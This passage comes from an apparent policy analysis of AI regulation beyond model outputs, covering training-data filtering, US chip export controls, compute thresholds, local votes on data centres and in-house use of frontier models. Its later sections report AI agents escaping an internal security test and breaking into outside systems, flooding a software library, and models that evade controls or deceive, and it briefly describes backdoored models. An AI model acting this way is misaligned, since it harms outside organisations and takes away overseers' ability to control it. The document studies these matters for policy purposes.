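Timing may also explain what the laws omit. All three predate *Deep Ignorance*, so legislators had little evidence that filtering could make a fairly large model safer. Copyright and privacy laws already existed, and disclosure could help people enforce them. American free-speech law also favours rules that inform consumers. Even the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a group concerned with public safety, begins its defence of AB 2013 by comparing the summary to an ingredient label.

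California's best-known follow-up bill, AB 412, is about identifying copyrighted works rather than safety. It stalled in 2025 (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*), and legislators took it up again in 2026. If missing evidence were the whole explanation, new bills should now be turning to safety. AB 412 is weak evidence against that explanation, because it is only one bill and dates from before the experiments, but it fits the view that copyright claimants keep the issue on the agenda.

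### Checking the data and losing useful knowledge

The best objections to stricter data rules are that officials could not check compliance and that filtering would remove knowledge people need. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information the bill demands often does not exist. The Senate committee's analysis supports this, quoting a finding that many companies do not record what their training data contains, even internally, because they fear finding personal or copyrighted material. That is a good reason not to demand a complete list for old datasets, but it does not excuse companies from keeping records of new ones.

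Officials could partly check a filter without seeing the data, by testing whether the model can answer questions on the filtered topics. Such tests need care, because a model can score well without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%, so they made stricter versions. Testing is far less useful for detecting tampering, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. For that, officials would have to rely on records of where the data came from.

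The experiments found little damage outside the filtered subject, but the subject itself may be valuable, as virology is to vaccine researchers who need a model that understands viruses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the skills for attacking and defending computers are intertwined, and that dangerous abilities might emerge from harmless data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering can be costly, make mistakes and lower the quality of a dataset. Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so it is most effective where it also removes the most useful material.

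A company that keeps its weights private can reduce this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material, since a filtered model can still use information it is given. If the company releases its weights, it cannot limit such a database to trusted users, because anyone can build their own.

A duty to filter every model's training data would therefore be hard to justify. There is a better case for requiring developers who release the weights of frontier models to report which dangerous subjects they filtered, how they tested the result and how much further training it took to undo the filter's effect. Some developers already filter for safety, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked at their public statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

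## Compute, from chip controls to data centres

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. One reason is that two companies can't both use the full capacity of one chip, while anyone can copy a dataset. Another is that very few companies supply compute. Nvidia designs 80% to 95% of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that leading factories use to print the finest circuits. If ease of enforcement decides which hidden layer governments regulate first, it should be compute.

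### Chip controls

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits, and a year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered those too.

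The pressure for these controls came from security officials and specialists. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China at least two generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. No scandal preceded the controls, and Congress did not vote on them, because a 2018 law had already given the executive branch the power to restrict exports. Schiff's finding that the public had no measurable influence on Congress over competition with China also suggests that the pressure did not come from the public.

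The 2022 controls are therefore strong evidence that governments can regulate a hidden layer without public attention. They also complicate Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since Nvidia lost sales even though few people were watching. Security officials follow Chinese technology full time and can take their case straight to the president, so they can partly substitute for public pressure.

Later decisions were more favourable to business. Amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule, issued that January, would have required licences for chip sales worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could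 sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but would now consider each one separately. The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

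| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to slower chips designed for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule covers sales worldwide and some model weights | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Looser |
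| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

National security concerns were enough to create the controls but not to keep them stable. A president could loosen rules that Congress had never voted on, and few voters followed them closely enough to object.

### The Megaspeed scandal

Many more people heard about chip controls in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that investigators suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's public statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia,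 which reinstated Huang within weeks. More than half of Americans thought the relationship had compromised national security, according to YouGov (2026).

On 16 November, days after the resignation, the government issued a rule on renting chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The earlier controls mainly covered where chips went and who bought them. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences wherever they bought chips. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips someone else owned in Malaysia.

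A company now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

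The rule defines "a large amount" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the limit. If each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic speed for training, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. The limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training such a model at one rented site, but the company could still divide smaller jobs between unlinked sites.

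The scandal was a focusing event for a hidden layer, but the idea for the rule predated it. Representative Michael Lawler had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House had already passed it. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

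The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. It involved a famous businessman, a suspected smuggling operation and a personal relationship, so journalists could cover it without explaining remote-access licences.

### Safety or rivalry?

The bureau's stated reasons for the November rule include some dangers that safety researchers also worry about. It said that remote access could support military programmes, cyber operations, weapons development and disinformation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But the details of the controls suggest that rivalry with China matters more. The US government takes a quarter of a chip's price, which does not make the chip less dangerous. The cap on H200 shipments depends on how many chips American customers buy, not on what a Chinese company could build with the chips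 it receives. The controls also do not restrict what American companies train at home, though these companies make the most capable models.

The Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety rule. It offered buyers access to advanced chips and models if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule formally removed that restriction.

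Biden had also tried to use compute for safety within the United States. His 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government the location and capacity of large computing clusters. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regular reports on frontier development, which would have included the results of tests where people try to make a model misbehave. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, ending the duty to report American clusters, but the controls on China remained.

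This comparison suggests that national security can replace public attention mainly when a foreign rival is involved. One important exception is that, according to Brennen, the Trump administration had by July 2026 restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge American models on national security grounds. However, those decisions concern the release of models, not the compute companies use to train them.

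Chip controls may still make AI safer as a side effect. Senators who wrote to the Commerce Department in November cited estimates that China's frontier AI was six to nine months behind. American companies could use such a lead to test their models for longer, but no export rule requires them to.

The controls also fail to stop some chips. Industry analysts estimate in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, about the power of eight to eleven of the buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that shortages also encourage companies to develop more efficient algorithms, as may have happened at DeepSeek. Other developers can copy these algorithms, so over time the controls could make compute less useful for regulating anyone.

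### Compute thresholds

AI law also uses compute to decide which models or companies have legal duties. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a developer must take steps such as testing the model or publishing a safety framework. The threshold does not limit how much computing the developer may do.

Developers can estimate the amount before training starts. During training, a model processes each token in two stages. It first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations for each parameter, or weight: one multiplication and one addition. It then works out how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

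training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (10¹²) and is trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, leading models seemed to use about that many tokens at the time.

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is nine times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 10% below California's 10²⁶. EU law would presume that the model posed systemic risk, while California would count it as a frontier model only if the developer trained it on about 11% more text. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

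The formula describes pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Caputo warned in January 2025 that companies were getting more of their improvements from other sources, especially from "reasoning" models, which developers train further by rewarding them for solving problems. The laws can cover this further training. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training. A regulator then has to add up the computation from many separate rounds of training instead of checking one large run.

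Neither law's threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Answering takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model uses about 10¹⁵ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as many, and it may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. This doesn't change its training total, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

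A developer can also make a model look cheap by leaving out some of its development costs. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure excluded the training of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. The paper recommends counting everything a project spends, including on failed versions, and requiring an itemised report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded versions. This disagreement could decide which companies a law covers, though few voters will ever hear of it.

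Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as removing child abuse material from training data, so that companies are not penalised for it. They also want a separate threshold for cost. Generating text with a model takes a lot of compute but is cheaper than paying people to write it, so a developer could stay below a threshold for compute or cost alone by switching methods.

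Defenders of thresholds accept that compute is a rough measure of danger. Governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler see it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can also calculate it before training, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The EU's law works roughly this way. Its threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

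This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds cover some harmless models, because the developer of such a model loses little by testing it. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, since officials have to know about a model before they can designate it. Caputo thinks the EU has implicitly relied on there being only a few leading companies to watch. If cheaper methods let many more companies reach the frontier, officials will need other information, such as how much compute each company uses to answer questions. Entity-based regulation would avoid some of the counting but miss small developers.

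### Data centres become a public issue

Data centres can now decide elections, while operation counts have never drawn much public interest. According to Brennen, state laws on data centres did little except offer tax breaks for about 15 years. States then passed 37 data centre laws in 2025 and another 28 by 1 July 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. Only a handful of the 2025 laws imposed new conditions, such as separate electricity rates, but many of the 2026 laws gave states more control, in both Republican and Democratic states.

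| Subject | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Oklahoma requires special rates so that large users pay the costs they cause |
| Power contracts and water | Alabama's utility regulator reviews contracts with very large customers; Idaho limits where data centres can buy cooling water |
| Tax | Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment; Maine excluded data centres from another |
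| Siting | Maine and New York legislators passed bills to pause construction; Maine's governor vetoed one, and New York's was awaiting a decision in July |

Voters went further in the elections of 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and that opponents of data centres won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that 13 of the 41 were proposals in favour of data centres, which voters rejected, although CNBC described all 41 as restrictions.

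| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a proposal that favoured data centres | 13 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about data centres' water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on local grids. More than half of the data centre measures were in Ohio, where 71% of people in an October poll supported a temporary ban on new construction.

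The ballot results probably exaggerate national opposition, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a data centre is already controversial. In YouGov's November poll, 61% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans said that new data centres were bad for the country. Still, the votes show that compute, unlike scaffolding or internal deployment, has become a prominent political issue in many places.

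None of the data centre laws that Brennen describes or the ballot measures that Bonatesta lists deals with AI safety. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, comes close to the subject by requiring a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over 500,000 gallons of water daily. Twenty megawatts could run about 14,000 H100 chips, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment. At the training speed assumed above, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months.

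Grove City's limit is therefore close to the size of a site that could train a frontier model within a year. But its voters will decide on the land, power and water, and the developer does not have to tell them whether the chips will train a model or store personal files.

Some of the new state laws could help safety regulators by accident. Researchers already estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply, so official figures on electricity use would improve those estimates. Alabama's regulator may learn which companies are signing the largest power contracts, but neither the contracts nor the electricity figures would show what the computers are doing.

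### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

Local opposition to data centres could affect safety even if voters care only about their bills. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of compute, so they may train new models more slowly if they cannot build enough data centres. Safety researchers and lawmakers would then have more time to prepare.

This depends on whether a shortage of sites limits the supply of compute. ABC News reports that chip factories and memory suppliers have struggled to keep up with demand. While chips are scarce, a company that loses a vote in Ohio can install the same chips in Texas, and total compute hardly changes. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise to about $700 billion in 2026. Companies with that much money can afford to look for another site. Refusals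 would have a larger effect if they became common enough to make land and power scarcer than chips.

Even a real shortage might not slow the riskiest work. A developer with too little compute has to choose between training new models, running them for customers and using them in-house. It could keep its training runs going by raising prices or limiting free users. A shortage would also help companies that already own large sites, and would raise costs for hospitals and universities that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

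Companies could build abroad instead, where American officials have less control. Trump wants to prevent this. On 20 November he said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", though he gave few details and had not briefed his officials. If he enforces such a policy while more American towns refuse to host data centres, construction could slow considerably. The causes would be electricity bills and rivalry with China, and the slowdown would affect careful and careless developers alike.

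Slowing construction is therefore a poor substitute for a safety rule. A state could instead make a tax break or a large power contract conditional on the operator reporting very large training runs. The exemption for data centres in Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws might partly protect such a condition, although federal officials could argue that it really regulates AI models. Public anger about data centres would give legislators a reason to act, but someone would first have to draft the proposal and persuade people worried about water that the proposal matters.

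The EU already has a similar duty, which requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. Legislators adopted this rule while negotiating a broad AI law, without a wave of local votes against data centres. Compute has since drawn far more attention from American voters, but the resulting rules cover land, water and electricity. A hidden layer can thus become a major public issue while lawmakers continue to neglect its use for safety.

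## Models used only inside the company

A company needs a very large building to train a frontier model, but its staff can then use the model for months without anyone outside knowing it exists. Kwon and Casper distinguish this internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building the model. A model in internal deployment already does work the company relies on.

### What makes in-house use risky

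Customers usually reach a model through a limited connection that the company measures and logs. Employees can have much deeper access, and some can change the model's standing instructions, connect it to other tools, or let it direct other AI systems with little human oversight. An employee could turn such a system towards a harmful goal deliberately, or accidentally through a badly written instruction. It may also be a "helpful-only" version, which would not refuse harmful requests.

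In-house models can work with data that no customer would see. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok to read every post on X and watch more than 100 million videos a day to match users with content. They also describe a company using detailed records of people's emotional responses to make its products more engaging, where users would notice only that the products had become harder to stop using.

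Companies also use AI to develop new AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's model, Claude, plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and outsiders cannot check it.

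If Claude's 26% share measured working time and Claude did its part instantly, the company would finish the same research in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast, rather than 26% faster. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to supervise Claude, or larger, if Claude runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

A faulty research model could cause harm without any customer using it. If it can edit code and launch training runs, it can affect how later models behave. A safety check on one model may miss a problem that develops over several. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that automated research could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work.

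Strict rules on release could make the problem worse. A company that can profit from using a model in-house may keep it there rather than put it through the tests required for a public product, and it can still publish what the model produces. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Outsiders could read the proof but could not test the model that helped to find it.

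### Four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Does in-house use count? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties apply since August 2025; signing the code is voluntary | Probably, in many cases | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
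| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, in nearly the same words as California's law | Similar summaries and reports, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | Not enacted | Partly; the main penalty applies only to release | Code, data and model weights, if officials ask for them |

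Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill its legislature passed required yearly outside audits, a requirement that California dropped from SB 53. If the audits cover in-house use as well as released models, auditors could check claims that California's officials have to take on trust.

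### What counts as in-house use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model in-house without having to publish a report on it. But both laws require large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also explain how they review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

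Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose a company gives a new model to 40 researchers, who let it run experiments every night. The company could call this limited use, because few people have access, while a regulator could call it extensive, because the research now depends on the model.

Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to define more clearly when a law covers models used inside a company. First, the law could apply when a model does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, but officials would then have to rely on the company's description of the work. Second, the law could limit how much computation a model performs in-house.

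A computation limit would be easy to check, but it could miss riskier uses that need less computation. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 employees each have a trillion-parameter model process 10 million tokens a day. At two operations per parameter for each token, together they use 2 × 10²² operations a day and reach the limit after 50 days. Ten researchers working at the same rate would take more than 13 years to reach it, even if they were using the model for something riskier, such as designing its successor.

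The EU's rules are harder to interpret. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include in-house systems, but its duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the EU market. Kwon and Casper connect the two provisions through a passage in the preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company normally does this when it gives an in-house model tools and access to its computers.

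The EU AI Act exempts systems built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers work such as training a deliberately flawed model to study its behaviour, but not using AI to speed up a commercial product. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* is more cautious, calling it uncertain whether the act applies to purely internal models. That caution seems justified, because the argument that it does depends on the preamble, and an American company may never use the model in Europe.

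The federal bill covers in-house models but could do little about them. It would make developers give officials their code, training data and model weights on request. However, its ban on deploying a model without complying could not stop in-house use, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer".

### Checking a system that keeps changing

A public product usually has versions, partly because customers need it to work predictably, but an in-house model may never have a release date. Engineers can train it on the company's code one week, give it a new tool the next, and make several copies that develop separately. Staff may start by experimenting with the model and gradually come to depend on it, without anyone making a decision that could legally count as deployment.

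SB 53 and the RAISE Act address models used only inside the company partly through summaries of the risk from internal use, which developers must normally submit every three months. Much could change between summaries. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, a period in which a quarterly schedule would have produced about two summaries.

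The laws also make developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A company that changes a model a little every day could treat each change as minor, even if the model in March is far more capable than the one it assessed in January.

The EU's code of practice fits this kind of change better. It calls for new assessments during a model's life, and mentions giving the model extra tools or more computation for answering questions as reasons to update a report. But the developer has to reassess only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds. The company makes that judgement, and outsiders would struggle to challenge it without knowing what had changed.

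### What officials can find out

A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding information from it, but with in-house models, officials may need the information to establish that the law applies. They cannot tell whether a company has passed a compute threshold or is using the model unless the company tells them. Under the federal bill, a company could run a powerful model for years without handing over any information, because officials would not know to ask.

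Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to renew every two years. This partly solves the problem, because officials will know which companies to watch, but the register will not list the models those companies use in-house.

European officials also get less information about an in-house model than about a released one. Under the code of practice, a developer must provide a detailed report, with test results, when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, officials mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures.

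Another weakness of California's summaries, the Institute for Law & AI points out, is that a developer only has to summarise the assessments it chooses to carry out. A company that investigates its in-house risks thoroughly may have worrying results to report that a less thorough company would have missed. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a similar concern about legal duties that begin when a company finds its model deceiving people.

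Employees may be the most reliable source of information about models used only inside the company. SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns. An engineer who uses the model every day but has no role in managing its risks does not have these protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

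Officials cannot independently verify the summaries. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will therefore have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. The group campaigns for stricter AI rules.

### What regulators have received

The best-documented report concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

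OpenAI's duty to report the incident may have depended on the involvement of a model the public could use. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, and its involvement alone could not have triggered the duty. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Sol's involvement brought the incident within the law, so OpenAI also had to report what the internal model had done. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

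OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with packages. It has not said whether it reported a third incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The law's wording may be one reason. The AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches.

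SB 53 would also often not cover a break-in of this kind. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. When an incident qualifies, the company must report only its date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Officials cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

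Large developers should have been sending California their confidential summaries during 2026. Incident reports are also exempt from public records law, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The state will publish only combined, anonymous figures on incidents, starting in January 2027. These figures may show how many incidents companies reported, but not how many they failed to report or what the summaries contained. New York's duties have not yet begun.

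### The autumn of 2026

Internal deployment had attracted little public attention before the summer's break-ins, which had identifiable victims outside the AI companies. Departing employees then kept it in the news. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company.

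On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", while OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

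*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that three Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, responded within about a day. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside AI companies, and Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Both proposals cover much more than the release of models. Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen demanded urgent action without specifying what Congress should require.

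The senators could draw on existing proposals. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear material and dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. This arrangement is based on the supervision of large banks and nuclear power stations, where officials can watch managers make decisions.

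Campaign groups had also begun to address in-house use explicitly. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The following month the same group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such disclosures would give officials the kind of figure that Anthropic published voluntarily, and officials could compare companies if they all measured it the same way.

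In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies made a voluntary joint commitment on frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation. A company could still abandon such a commitment if keeping it became expensive.

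California produced the most detailed official plan. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety proposals amid alarm over the break-ins, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations followed on 18 November, six days before the report on unreleased models. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out, the state would:

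- set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies
- require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment
- order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
- have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The Institute for Law & AI recommended more specific changes to SB 53. Developers would have to report any general-purpose model that evades their controls, even if nobody is hurt. This would include models below the compute threshold or still in training. Regular risk reports would replace the current summaries, and officials could examine the systems involved in an incident.

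None of these recommendations had become law by early December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A first bill appeared on 7 December. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can spend on recursive self-improvement and require monthly safety reports verified by outsiders, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Unlike the compute thresholds in existing laws, this limit would restrict how a company uses its own chips.

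### Did attention lead lawmakers inwards?

These events contradict a strong version of the hypothesis, in which attention to visible harm keeps lawmakers focused on outputs. Most of the autumn's proposals would cover training, development or in-house use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already covered in-house use in 2025, before the break-ins drew attention to it.

A weaker version of the hypothesis fits better. Newsom vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, and the legislature removed audits from SB 53 in 2025. He returned to both ideas after AI agents attacked other organisations. The break-ins drew attention to the problem, and proposals from the earlier bill were ready for use. The November leak came too late to influence California's plan.

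The explanation that lawmakers regulate wherever harm occurs fits almost as well, because in-house models had begun to cause harm, but the timing slightly favours the explanation based on attention. OpenAI's agents had already flooded the software library in May, but the public learned about it only after the Hugging Face break-in. Officials could not respond to a harm they did not know about, so harm in a hidden layer may have to become public before it can influence the law.

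Industry resistance is a weaker explanation here than it was in 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, so a company may welcome a rule that slows its rivals as much as itself. OpenAI may also have expected stricter rules and wanted to influence them. Its general support for stronger safeguards doesn't show whether it would accept examiners in its offices.

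The public's interest in internal deployment is uncertain. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Since the poll combined the two subjects, many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Journalists can also present an issue about internal models as one about products. The headline *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) mentions only releases, although the plan also covers training and development.

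### Objections to inspecting in-house models

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. The design of an unreleased model may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival could learn a lot from its test results. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from their published frameworks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The need for secrecy is a strong argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against showing it to officials. American drug companies give the FDA detailed trial plans before they test a medicine on people, and nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

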